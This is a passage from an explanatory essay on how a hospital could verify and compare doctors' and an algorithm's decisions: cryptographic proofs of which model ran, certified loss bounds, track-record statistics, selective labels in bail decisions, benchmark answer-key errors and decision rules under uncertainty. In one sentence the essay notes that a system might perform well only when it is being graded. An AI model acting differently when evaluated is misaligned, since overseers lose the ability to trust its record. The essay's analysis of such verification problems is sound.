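Kroll and colleagues propose tools from cryptography that can settle the question while the rule stays secret. One is a *commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. The vendor combines its program with a long random number and feeds both into a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. The string reveals nothing useful about the program, but nobody can feasibly find a second program that fits it. The other tool is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The hospital could use them as follows:

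1. Before the first patient arrives, the vendor publishes its commitment.
2. Outside testers try the program on past cases, and the vendor proves that they are testing the program in the envelope.
3. When the program decides about a patient, the vendor produces a proof that the committed program, given her chart, gives this decision.
4. The hospital, a regulator or the patient's lawyer runs a short checking program on the proof. If the vendor has changed the weights or overruled the output, the check fails.

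A short check can cover billions of calculations. Roughly, the vendor encodes the whole calculation as polynomials, commits to them, and must then give their values at points that it could not choose in advance. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. If the vendor cheats at any step, its polynomials differ from the correct ones, so checking a random point will almost certainly expose the cheating.

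Until recently, these proofs were far too slow to be practical for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that needed about 44 minutes to prove a single token (a word or part of a word) from a language model with 7 billion weights. Another took 986 seconds for the commitment and then 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights.

By November 2026 the cost was much lower. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and cost 6.4 cents for a request of that length. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one leaks a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. For now, Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

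Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which hides the weights. Anthropic worries that a customer can't tell whether a reply came from the model she paid for or from a cheaper one that a middleman substituted. FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion weights, about 16 billion of them active for each token. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it adds 70 to 95 times the normal amount of computation. Yang's *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (2026) reports that the vendor spends about 39 minutes making the commitment, and that a customer can check a proof in 17 seconds on a home computer. A program that only answers "treat" or "don't treat" could be much smaller than these language models, and its answers could take less computation to prove.

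Anyone relying on such a proof needs to know exactly what it covers. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token, and Solberg notes that a reply that has been cut short still passes as a complete, shorter one. "Give the drug" would pass even if the model had gone on to write "unless she has an ulcer". Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including where it stops. Both systems need a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, which behaves slightly differently from the original. Sable's version of the 32-billion-weight model picked the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. The hospital should therefore test the version that the vendor will run.

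A valid proof shows only which program ran, so a bad program passes as easily as a good one. When the laboratory changes the units of its blood test, the committed algorithm will misread the charts and treat the wrong patients, and each decision will still come with a valid proof. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity doesn't make a rule good policy, but they think similar methods can establish some further properties, such as that a lender's program never used an applicant's race. Even then, the program may discriminate through other information.

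Nobody can produce a proof like this about a doctor's brain, but commitments can still establish what a person did, if not why. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a system in which judges and police publish commitments to their secret surveillance actions, then prove that they have behaved consistently without revealing the details. Similarly, a doctor could deposit a written prescribing rule, and an auditor could later compare her decisions with it. This would work only if the rule were exact enough for the auditor to apply without her, and a hospital that had such a rule would need her judgment less.

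### Recommendations with a bound on the loss

The checks so far leave out what the hospital most wants to know, which is how badly a decision could turn out. Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, approach this through statistics. They want an analyst to deliver a recommendation together with a *certificate*, an upper limit on its loss that holds with a stated confidence. In their notation, Y is the data, θ is the unknown state of the world, δ(Y) is the recommended action and R(Y) is the limit. The guarantee is

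P( L(δ(Y), θ) ≤ R(Y) ) ≥ 1 − α

where L is the loss and α is the accepted chance of error. If α is 0.05, the loss stays within the limit at least 95 percent of the time.

The method begins with a confidence set, the range of states that are plausible given the data. The analyst finds the largest loss that each action could have within that range, recommends the action whose largest loss is smallest, and reports that loss as the certificate. If the range contains the true state, the actual loss can't exceed the reported one. The range contains the true state at least 95 percent of the time, so the certificate holds at least that often. Andrews and Chen also prove that the analyst needs no other method, because for any certified decision, this method can produce one whose reported loss is no larger, or is larger only by an amount as small as she likes.

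Suppose the hospital has given the blood thinner to 100 similar patients, and that it helped 62 and harmed 38. The unknown state is q, the share of all such patients who would benefit. A standard approximation puts the lower end of the 95 percent range at

0.62 − 1.645 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100) ≈ 0.54

Under the hospital's scoring, treating such patients has an average loss of 1 − 2q. In the worst case, q is 0.54 and the average loss is −0.08, a gain of 0.08 per patient. Not treating always has a loss of 0, so the analyst recommends treatment and certifies an average gain of at least 0.08.

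Suppose instead that the hospital had treated only 25 patients and helped 16. The observed share is slightly higher, at 64 percent, but the lower end of the range falls to about 48 percent. Treatment could then lose about 0.04 per patient, so the analyst recommends against it.

The hospital can use certificates without redoing the analysis. Andrews and Chen consider someone choosing between a recommendation and a safe option with a known loss C, where all losses lie between 0 and 1. If she adopts the recommendation only when the certificate is no higher than C, her loss can exceed C only when the certificate fails. This happens with probability at most α, and her loss is then at most 1, so her expected loss is no more than C + α(1 − C). For the hospital, the loss from treating is the share of patients harmed, and the loss from not treating is 0.5. With α = 0.05, its expected loss is at most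 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.525. In the hospital's own points, this is an expected loss of at most 0.05 per patient, even allowing for misleading data.

An analyst can certify a doctor's policy as readily as an algorithm's, because certification doesn't require knowing how a recommendation was reached. Certification can also change which of the two looks better. For example, the doctors might score 0.30 over many years of records, with a certified minimum of 0.27, while the algorithm scores 0.40 in a short trial, with a certified minimum of 0.22. The algorithm then has the higher estimate but the lower guarantee. Andrews and Chen found real cases like this when they used certificates to choose between language models. Whether the hospital should prefer the better guarantee depends on how much weight the worst case deserves.

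The guarantee depends on several assumptions, and the hospital could easily break them. Future patients must come from the same population as the recorded ones, the laboratory must not have changed its units in between, and the statistical model behind the range must be right. An analyst who examines twenty groups of patients and reports the most promising one needs a range that holds for all twenty at once, because about one in twenty separate ranges would miss the true value. The 95 percent describes how often the method succeeds over repeated sets of data. The limit applies to an average, so an excellent certificate for her group does not guarantee a good decision for the woman with the ulcer.

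Testing from outside cannot rule out every hidden defect, since a decision-maker can do well on every case that the testers try and badly on one that they don't. The hospital can still combine several partial checks:

| Check | Doctor | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Check the answer itself | Works for doses and drug conflicts, but can't show that the patient will benefit | The same |
| Check the explanation against the evidence | Works for facts that a colleague can look up | The same, though long explanations can raise trust without helping people spot errors |
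| Prove which rule produced the decision | Only by comparing decisions with an exact written rule | Possible with cryptography, at roughly 40 to 95 times the normal computing cost for large language models |
| Certify a limit on the average loss | Possible with enough recorded outcomes, if future patients resemble past ones | The same, as long as the vendor doesn't change the program |
| Compare past decisions with outcomes | Possible, where the hospital recorded the outcomes | The same |
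| Put the same case again | Difficult, because the doctor may remember the patient | Easy, if the vendor keeps the program and its settings fixed |
| Follow every step | Not possible, and the doctor's own account may be wrong | The steps are visible, but few have a known meaning |

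## How much can a track record prove?

A hospital that can't follow its doctors' reasoning, or its algorithm's, can still count how their patients fared. Researchers have compared experts with formulas this way for almost a century, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. Recht reports the results of Burgess's parole study, in which two psychiatrists and a points score predicted whether men would keep to their parole. The psychiatrists were right 85 and 80 percent of the time when they predicted that a man would comply, and 30 and 51 percent of the time when they predicted a violation. The score was right for 86 percent of the men it predicted would comply and 51 percent of those it predicted would not. It also made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could say that they were uncertain.

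The dozen or so studies in Meehl's 1954 book had similar results, and he kept collecting such studies for decades. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons between clinicians and mechanical rules. The rules did better by about five percentage points or more in 46 percent of the comparisons, and the two were within about five points of each other in 48 percent. Clinicians did clearly better in fewer than 6 percent. A 2006 review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 48 predictions and favored statistical methods in 52 percent of them and clinicians in 10 percent. These figures are a good reason for the hospital to test an algorithm, but not to use one without testing it, because some formulas lost to clinicians and many only tied.

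### Do averages favor the formula?

Recht accepts the results but thinks the comparison is set up to favor statistical methods. He argues that if decision-makers are judged by their average score, the best way to decide must be statistical. Under the hospital's scoring, for example, treating a group of patients with identical charts raises the average score whenever q, the share who would benefit, is above one half. The best choice depends only on q, so a doctor who knows nothing beyond the chart can match the best rule but never beat it.

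The argument is correct, but it applies only to a rule that is given q. A real formula has to estimate q from past patients, and the estimates can be poor when the chart has so many entries that hardly any two patients match. Clinicians could have matched or beaten such formulas, and in a few of Grove's comparisons they clearly did. It is therefore an empirical finding that formulas so rarely lost, not a consequence of the scoring.

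Doctors may also know things that aren't in the chart. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. A clinician who knows about the leg will rightly ignore the 90 percent figure. Suppose that 100 patients have identical charts and 60 of them would benefit from the blood thinner. The best rule based on the chart treats all 100 and scores 60 − 40 = 20. A doctor who notices that ten of the other 40 look pale, and withholds the drug from those ten, scores 60 − 30 = 30.

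Another doctor might see pallor in 20 patients, of whom 12 would have benefited and 8 would not. She scores 48 − 32 = 16, so her judgment has lowered the score by four points. Both doctors may feel equally sure. Meehl proposed counting how often such hunches come true, and it is hard to see what else the hospital could do. Here, whichever has useful knowledge, the formula or the doctor, gets the higher average score.

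Recht's objection is stronger when it concerns what an average leaves out. Two decision-makers can both average 0.3 per patient while one does most of its harm to patients over 80. An average is also a poor guide to rare disasters, because one disaster in several thousand cases barely changes it.

### How many cases rule out a rare failure?

The hospital could confirm an ordinary difference in averages fairly quickly, but rare failures would take far longer to detect. With the doctors at 0.3 and the algorithm at 0.4, a trial with about 365 patients on each side would reduce the margin of error on the difference to 0.1.

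Suppose that a decision-maker makes a fatal mistake in a share p of cases, and that the cases are independent. The chance of getting through n cases without a fatal mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean cases, the hospital can exclude failure rates above p with 95 percent confidence once

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p

| Failure rate to exclude | Cases needed with no failure |
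|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

"95 percent confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above p, a clean run this long would happen less than 5 percent of the time. A single failure raises the number of cases the hospital needs to exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000 to about 4,740.

The first review stage in Utah's agreement with Doctronic covers 250 renewals. If none of them contained a dangerous mistake, the state could rule out a dangerous-mistake rate above about 1.2 percent. If the 1,000 renewals in the second stage also had none, it could rule out a rate above about 0.24 percent. This is useful, but a program that renewed a million prescriptions at that rate would still make 2,400 dangerous mistakes.

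An algorithm can build a record faster than a doctor. A doctor who considers 20 patients a week for the drug needs about three years to see 2,995 of them, while a program running in fifty hospitals might need three weeks. But if the vendor changes the program, the count should start again, unless there is good reason to think the change doesn't matter.

The calculation above assumes that mistakes occur independently, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the algorithm treats 3,000 patients without a fatal mistake while the laboratory reports its blood test in the old units. None of those cases tests the algorithm with the new units. When the units change, the algorithm misreads many charts at once, and the calculation no longer gives the correct risk.

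### Driverless cars

In the best-known use of this calculation, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to travel without a death. If there were one death, they would need about 435 million miles in total.

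Waymo's taxi service is now close to that scale, with more than 220 million driverless miles by March 2026, according to EVwire. Even if nobody had died in a crash during those miles, the record would rule out only death rates above about 1.36 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. At more than 4 million miles a week, the fleet should have passed 275 million in the summer of 2026.

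The record is much more informative about crashes that happen more often. Compared with a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities, Waymo's cars had 707 fewer injury crashes and 306 fewer crashes in which an airbag opened, a reduction of 82 percent for each. For injury crashes, that works out to about 155, where human drivers would have had about 860. In an earlier update, at about 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

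Waymo made these comparisons itself, and they depend on the human benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) built its benchmark from state mileage figures and police-reported crashes, so the comparison is valid only if the human miles resemble Waymo's in road type and time of day. But the benchmark would have to overstate human injury crashes more than fivefold to erase an 82 percent reduction, which is unlikely. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for other companies, which have to report their crashes but not their miles, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety points out in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

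A fall in injury crashes suggests a fall in deaths but doesn't prove it, because fatal crashes may have different causes. Likewise, a low rate of minor bleeds at the hospital is encouraging, but a program with that record could still miss a fatal drug combination.

### The outcomes nobody sees

A car's owner finds out about a crash whoever was driving. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. The records show outcomes only for the people the judge let go, a problem known as *selective labels*. Suppose that a judge decided 100 cases, and that an algorithm later processed the same files:

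| Judge | Algorithm | Cases | Rearrested | Not rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 55 | 11 | 44 |
| Release | Detain | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Detain | Release | 10 | unknown | unknown |
| Detain | Detain | 15 | unknown | unknown |

An error here means releasing someone who is then rearrested, or detaining someone who would not have been rearrested if released. The judge made 19 errors of the first kind and between 0 and 25 of the second, so her total is between 19 and 44. The algorithm's total is between 23 and 48.

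The difference between the judge's and the algorithm's error counts has tighter limits. Where the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases cancel out. Among the 20 people whom only the algorithm would have detained, it was wrong about 12 and the judge was wrong about 8. If u of the ten people whom only the judge detained would have been rearrested if released, the algorithm makes 2u − 6 more errors than the judge overall. It could therefore make anywhere from 6 fewer errors to 14 more, and the two make the same number when u is 3.

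The records don't determine u, so an analyst who wants a single number has to make an assumption. She might assume that detained people behave like released people with similar files. If the ten resemble the 55 whom both would have released, 20 percent of them would be rearrested, u is 2, and the algorithm makes two fewer errors than the judge. But the judge may have detained these ten because of something that isn't in the file, such as a threat made in court. If that doubles their rate to 40 percent, u is 4 and the judge makes two fewer errors than the algorithm.

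Statisticians call the first assumption "missing at random". Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy for two groups and its fairness between them. The data determine that trade-off exactly if outcomes are missing at random, but usually give only a range if the analyst assumes nothing about who was released. Even then, for one common way of measuring accuracy and fairness, she can sometimes show that an algorithm already in use is a poor choice whatever the missing outcomes were. In those cases, Liu and colleagues construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. Their paper is a preliminary draft, and they have not yet applied the method to real data.

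Differences between judges can also narrow the range. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) uses the fact that many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so a defendant whom one judge detained might have gone free under another. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, 14 of whom are rearrested, and a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, 20 of whom are rearrested. The strict judge's cases alone imply that 14 to 54 percent of such defendants would be rearrested if all were released. The lenient judge's cases narrow this to 20 to 40 percent.

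Chen and colleagues also show when an exact answer is possible. The lenient judge released 20 more people and had 6 more rearrests, a rate of 30 percent among the extra people. That rate holds for everyone only if, among defendants with similar files, a person's risk is unrelated to how much the choice of judge affects his release. Chen and colleagues consider this kind of condition too strict for many real cases. Judges probably agree about the most dangerous defendants and differ over borderline ones, which would violate the condition.

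The hospital's records have the same gap. If the algorithm would treat 20 of every 100 patients whom the doctors leave untreated, past records don't show whether those 20 would have benefited. They could raise or lower the algorithm's score per patient by up to 0.2, twice its lead of 0.1. The hospital could learn the algorithm's true score from a trial in which the algorithm decides, but that means treating patients against the doctors' judgment.

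### A randomized test in a Wisconsin court

A court can learn a good deal without letting the algorithm decide. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge must choose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk that he will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of the cases.

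The team analyzed 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial, and treats the results as an illustration of its method, not as the trial's final findings. Ben-Michael and colleagues give the counts in a 2024 version of the paper:

| Judge's decision | Formula's recommendation | Judge alone (943 cases) | Judge shown the recommendation (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
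| Signature bond | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

The judge disagreed with the formula in about 30 percent of cases without seeing its recommendation and in about 24 percent after seeing it. In most disagreements, the formula recommended the harsher decision.

To find out whether the recommendations made the judge more accurate, the researchers had to measure a change in something they couldn't see, the number of people who got cash bail needlessly. They could do so because chance had formed the two groups. The share of defendants who would commit no new crime on a signature bond should be the same in both, apart from luck. Each of these defendants gets either a signature bond, which is correct, or needless bail. So if correct signature bonds rise by two percentage points, needless bail must fall by two:

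needless bail with advice − needless bail without = correct bonds without advice − correct bonds with

The researchers can observe every term on the right. They found no significant change in needless bail, in new crimes by people on signature bonds, or in the two errors combined, and the estimates were fairly precise. The recommendations brought the judge's decisions closer to the formula's without making them noticeably more accurate.

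The formula never decided a case alone, so its errors can only be estimated within upper and lower limits, as in the table of 100 defendants. Even so, the formula alone would clearly have imposed more needless bail than the judge did, with no clear advantage in preventing new crimes. Its total error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's among non-white defendants.

Whether the data favor the judge depends on how much weight needless bail is given. For new crimes, Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge preferable if one needless bail decision counts at least 1.78 times as much as one signature bond followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the overall results don't show which is better, so they can't settle the choice for someone who weighs the two errors equally. In the 2024 version of the paper, the threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime.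 The formula was not clearly preferable at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

The same method can test any program that can process the old files. The team tried Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and found that it would have imposed more needless bail than the judge in every group of defendants. That result shouldn't be assumed to hold for the much stronger models that now exist. Other studies of bail have favored algorithms. According to Chen and colleagues, a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in judges' leniency to show that an algorithm could outperform some judges in reducing repeat offenses. The Dane County result therefore applies only to one simple formula in one court, where the judge could also see more information than the formula used.

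The framework is limited because it defines an error by what a defendant would do on a signature bond and leaves out whether cash bail would have prevented the crime. The hospital would make the same mistake if it gave a drug to everyone likely to have a stroke, including people the drug can't help.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also propose a cautious rule for combining the judge and the formula. The judge follows the formula only in types of case where it makes fewer errors even at the unfavorable end of the range. In the example of 100 defendants, the unfavorable end is 14 extra errors, so the judge would ignore the formula. Under the rule, judges in Dane County would follow the formula only for defendants with a warning for violent crime and relatively high scores for the other two risks. The gain was tiny, at most 0.4 percentage points in the worst-case comparison of error rates.

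This rule favors the current decision-maker. If the algorithm were already making the decisions and the judge had to prove herself under the same rule, the algorithm would stay because it might make 6 fewer errors, the favorable end of the range. Since the same evidence would keep either one in place, a hospital that adopts the rule needs a separate reason for treating its doctors as the default. When the data give only a range like this, choosing between the two also requires a decision rule.

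### Which doctors would the algorithm beat?

Some doctors are much better than others, so doctors as a group have no single track record. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compares an algorithm with each doctor separately. It uses records from a free checkup for couples planning a pregnancy, offered in 31 Chinese provinces. The records include the doctors' judgments of which pregnancies were at risk and how those pregnancies ended. Selective labels are less of a problem here than in bail decisions, because the outcome can be observed whichever diagnosis the doctor gives.

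Their comparison uses two rates. The true positive rate is the share of abnormal births that a decision-maker flags in advance, and the false positive rate is the share of normal births that it flags. A program that produces a risk score raises an alarm when the score is above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff can catch more abnormal births, but it can also cause more false alarms. Plotting the two rates at every cutoff gives a curve. If the point for a doctor's own two rates lies below that curve, some cutoff would let the program catch more abnormal births than she does with no more false alarms.

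Many studies have found that the average doctor falls below the program's curve, which plots cases caught against false alarms, and concluded that the program is better. Feng and colleagues explain why this can mislead. Suppose two doctors differ only in how much they fear a missed case. The relaxed one catches 50 percent of abnormal births with 10 percent false alarms, the nervous one catches 90 percent with 50 percent false alarms, and both lie exactly on the program's curve. Their average is 70 percent caught with 30 percent false alarms. Because the curve bends, the program might catch 78 percent at that false alarm rate. It then appears to beat the doctors, although it has no better information than either of them.

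Luck also affects a doctor's track record. The median doctor in the study had about 400 diagnoses. If 5 percent of births were abnormal, only 20 of those diagnoses would count toward her true positive rate, and the margin of error would be more than 20 percentage points. Feng and colleagues therefore replaced a doctor only when a statistical test showed, at a 95 percent level of credibility, that the program was better.

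The program was better than 46.1 percent of the doctors by this standard. In a separate set of cases, the team replaced those doctors with the program and kept the others. The program and the remaining doctors caught 46.6 percent more abnormal births than the doctors had alone, and the false positive rate fell by 10.1 percent. The team replaced 51.2 percent of doctors who had worked only in township clinics and 39.8 percent of those who had worked only in county hospitals.

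The program wasn't especially good. Given one abnormal birth and one normal one, it ranked the abnormal one as riskier about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It could replace so many doctors because many of them were weak at this task. That may be partly because they usually never learned how the pregnancies ended. The method assumes that each doctor uses the same cutoff for all her patients. If a doctor deliberately accepts more false alarms for women who have already lost a pregnancy, the method may underrate her skill. Some doctors may have kept their jobs because they had too few cases for the test to detect a problem.

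The hospital could use the same approach. It may find that the algorithm should replace some doctors' decisions but not others', which a comparison with the average doctor would never reveal.

### When the answer key is wrong

All of these comparisons need a trusted list of right answers, and people usually write the list. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists who had worked out the answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several of them wrong, but when the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the corrections, Astra was right in every one of those cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

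Mistakes of this kind can greatly change how capable a system appears. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists recheck six well-known sets of test questions. In the three sets drawn from public sources, they found that only four of the 152 apparent AI failures they examined were real. The rest came from faulty questions, reference answers or grading. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18. After the corrections, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent.

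The new scores may be somewhat too high. For four of the six sets, the physicists checked only questions that the model had failed in every attempt, so they would have missed any wrong answer that a faulty key marked as right. A fair audit also rechecks a sample of the answers marked right.

Errors in an answer key do the most damage when the decision-maker is better than the people who wrote the key. If 6 percent of the key's answers are wrong, a perfect decision-maker scores 94 percent, and one that repeats every mistake in the key scores 100. A hospital that grades its algorithm by agreement with senior cardiologists could therefore reject it over cases where it was right and they were wrong. When the algorithm and the cardiologists disagree, someone who doesn't know which answer came from whom should review the case.

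The physicists could redo the calculation, while the hospital has to rely on recorded outcomes. These are better evidence than colleagues' opinions, but they also contain errors. A released defendant who commits a crime and is never caught counts as a success, and a doctor may attribute a death from bleeding to another cause.

### Will the next patients be like the last?

Even with a perfect record of past cases, the hospital would have to assume that future cases will resemble them. Recht considers this assumption the most worrying weakness of statistical rules, because populations change faster than people update the rules. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason. He writes that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades, although they stop working well within years.

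Doctors' records go out of date too, since the doctors who earned them retire or move to another hospital. Waymo's record comes from particular places, and the company reports results only for cities where it has driven enough miles for a statistical comparison. Even a hundred million miles in Phoenix could not test how its cars handle winter in a snowy city. A record can also mislead because the decision-maker knew that someone was keeping it. For example, a system might perform well only when it is being graded.

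A long record can even hide a recent failure. Suppose the hospital's algorithm has averaged 0.4 over 1,000 patients when the laboratory changes its units, and it averages −0.1 from then on. After 100 more patients, its overall average is still 0.355, above the doctors' 0.3, and it takes another 150 patients to fall below theirs. If the hospital looked at the latest 50 patients separately, it would see an average of about −0.1, with a margin of error of about 0.2, and could stop the algorithm about 200 patients sooner.

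## Which rule should settle the choice: average loss, worst case or greatest regret?

A record covers only past conditions, so the hospital also has to decide how much weight to give other conditions. Two people who agree on every figure can still disagree about that.

Suppose the hospital counts wrong decisions per 1,000 patients. A decision is wrong if the drug harms the patient, or if she goes without a drug that would have helped her. Under the hospital's scoring, each wrong decision takes one point off a perfect score. Most patients are ordinary cases, but an unfamiliar disease might spread and change how people respond to the drug. The losses below are new figures, chosen to make the rules easy to compare.

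| State | Doctors | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 100 | 50 |
| Unfamiliar disease | 280 | 300 |

### Four rules for one table

If the hospital can give each state s a probability p(s), it can compare averages. Let r(d, s) be the loss of decision-maker d in state s. The *expected loss* rule is to choose the d with the smallest

Σ p(s) × r(d, s)

With a 10 percent chance of the disease, the doctors' expected loss is 118 and the algorithm's is 75. The algorithm's expected loss is lower whenever the chance of the disease is below five sevenths, or about 71 percent.

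Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, used the term "Bayes solution" for the choice with the smallest average. But he thought that in many problems such probabilities either don't exist or are unknown to the person deciding. For those problems he considered the *minimax* rule reasonable, which is to choose the d with the smallest

max over s of r(d, s)

The doctors' largest loss is 280 and the algorithm's is 300, so a hospital that follows minimax keeps its doctors. Economists call the same rule maximin because they count payoffs instead of losses.

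Leonard Savage proposed a different way of looking at the worst case in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). Sinn (1980) also credits the economist Jürg Niehans, who had the idea in 1948. The *regret* of a decision-maker in a state is its shortfall from the best one available in that state:

regret(d, s) = r(d, s) − the smallest loss that any available decision-maker has in s

The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the d whose largest regret is smallest. In ordinary cases, the doctors' regret is 50 and the algorithm's is 0. If the disease spreads, the doctors' regret is 0 and the algorithm's is 20. The largest regret is 50 for the doctors and 20 for the algorithm, so under this rule the hospital should choose the algorithm.

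Minimax and minimax regret both ignore probabilities, but they lead to opposite choices because they treat the algorithm's loss of 300 under the unfamiliar disease differently. Minimax counts the whole loss against the algorithm, although the doctors would have lost 280 in the same state. Minimax regret counts only the 20 that the hospital could have avoided by choosing the doctors, which seems closer to what the hospital wants to know.

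The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise between hope and caution in 1951. With a worst-case weight w between 0 and 1, *Hurwicz's criterion* is to choose the d with the smallest

w × (largest loss) + (1 − w) × (smallest loss)

Setting w, the weight on the worst case, to 1 gives minimax, and setting it to 0 considers only the best case. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Hurwicz started from the weight on the best case, which is 1 − w here. The doctors score 100 + 180w and the algorithm 50 + 250w. Lower scores are better, so the hospital should keep the doctors only if w is above five sevenths. A hospital could apply the same formula to a system that may be pursuing the wrong goal, if it could put numbers on the best and worst outcomes.

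### Adding a hidden fault

Now suppose someone points out that the algorithm may have a hidden fault, such as misreading a blood test whose units have changed.

| State | Doctors' loss | Algorithm's loss | Doctors' regret | Algorithm's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar disease | 280 | 300 | 0 | 20 |
| Hidden fault | 100 | 400 | 0 | 300 |
| Largest | 280 | 400 | 50 | 300 |

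The doctors now win under both minimax and minimax regret. Under Hurwicz's criterion, the weight above which the hospital should keep them falls from 0.71 to 0.29. Expected loss may still favor the algorithm. With probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the averages are:

doctors: 0.80 × 100 + 0.15 × 280 + 0.05 × 100 = 127

algorithm: 0.80 × 50 + 0.15 × 300 + 0.05 × 400 = 105

The result changed only because someone added a row to the table, and another row could reverse it again. If an epidemic among the staff left exhausted doctors with a loss of 450 while the algorithm's loss stayed at 50, the doctors' largest loss would be 450 and their largest regret 400. The algorithm's would be 400 and 300, so it would win under both rules. The software's vendor and the doctors' union would probably write different lists of states, and the choice depends heavily on who writes the list. The hospital should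 therefore agree on the list, like the scoring, before anyone works out which candidate it favors.

The hospital could limit the list to realistic threats, a condition that *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) attributes to the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. But, as Sunstein notes, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic is already roughly judging its probability. The hospital probably cannot avoid such judgments altogether, since it could go on imagining faults forever.

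Giving every state the same probability doesn't solve the problem either. Sinn defends this "principle of insufficient reason" for cases of complete ignorance, while Sunstein calls it essentially arbitrary. In the hospital's case, the answer depends on how the states are divided. With the first two states, the average loss is 190 for the doctors and 175 for the algorithm. Adding the hidden fault changes the averages to 160 and 250, which favors the doctors. Listing ordinary cases separately for each day of the week then makes nine states, with averages of 120 and about 117, so the algorithm again has the lower loss.

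Expected loss is less sensitive to the list, because adding an unlikely state changes the average only slightly. But a state that nobody has thought of gets no weight at all. Savage, who became the best-known advocate of expected utility, recognized this limit. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, he held that his theory was valid only in a "small world", where it is always feasible to look before you leap. A hospital with a new kind of program probably doesn't operate in a small world.

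### What the worst-case rules leave out

Once the hidden fault is on the list, the algorithm's loss of 300 under the unfamiliar disease does not affect the choice under minimax or Hurwicz's criterion. The loss could be 60 or 390 and the choice would be the same. Hurwicz proved that this follows from assumptions that sound harmless, so any rule that avoids it must reject at least one of them. Arrow and Hurwicz later published a tidier version of the proof in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*.

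*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a simplified version. Suppose that the hospital's preferences are consistent and that it never prefers an option that is worse in every state. Suppose also that, because it has no probabilities, it doesn't care which state brings which loss. Finally, if no option's loss differs between two states, it doesn't matter whether the hospital lists them as two states or as one. The argument then runs as follows:

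1. Option X has losses of 100, 100 and 400 in three states. Option Y has losses of 400, 400 and 100.
2. Neither option's loss differs between the first two states, so the hospital can merge them. X becomes 100 and 400, and Y becomes 400 and 100. These are the same losses in a different order, so X and Y are equally good.
3. Y is also as good as an option with losses of 100, 400 and 400, which merely reorders it. So 100, 100, 400 is as good as 100, 400, 400.
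4. An option with losses of 100, 300 and 400 lies between those two, so it must be equally good as well.

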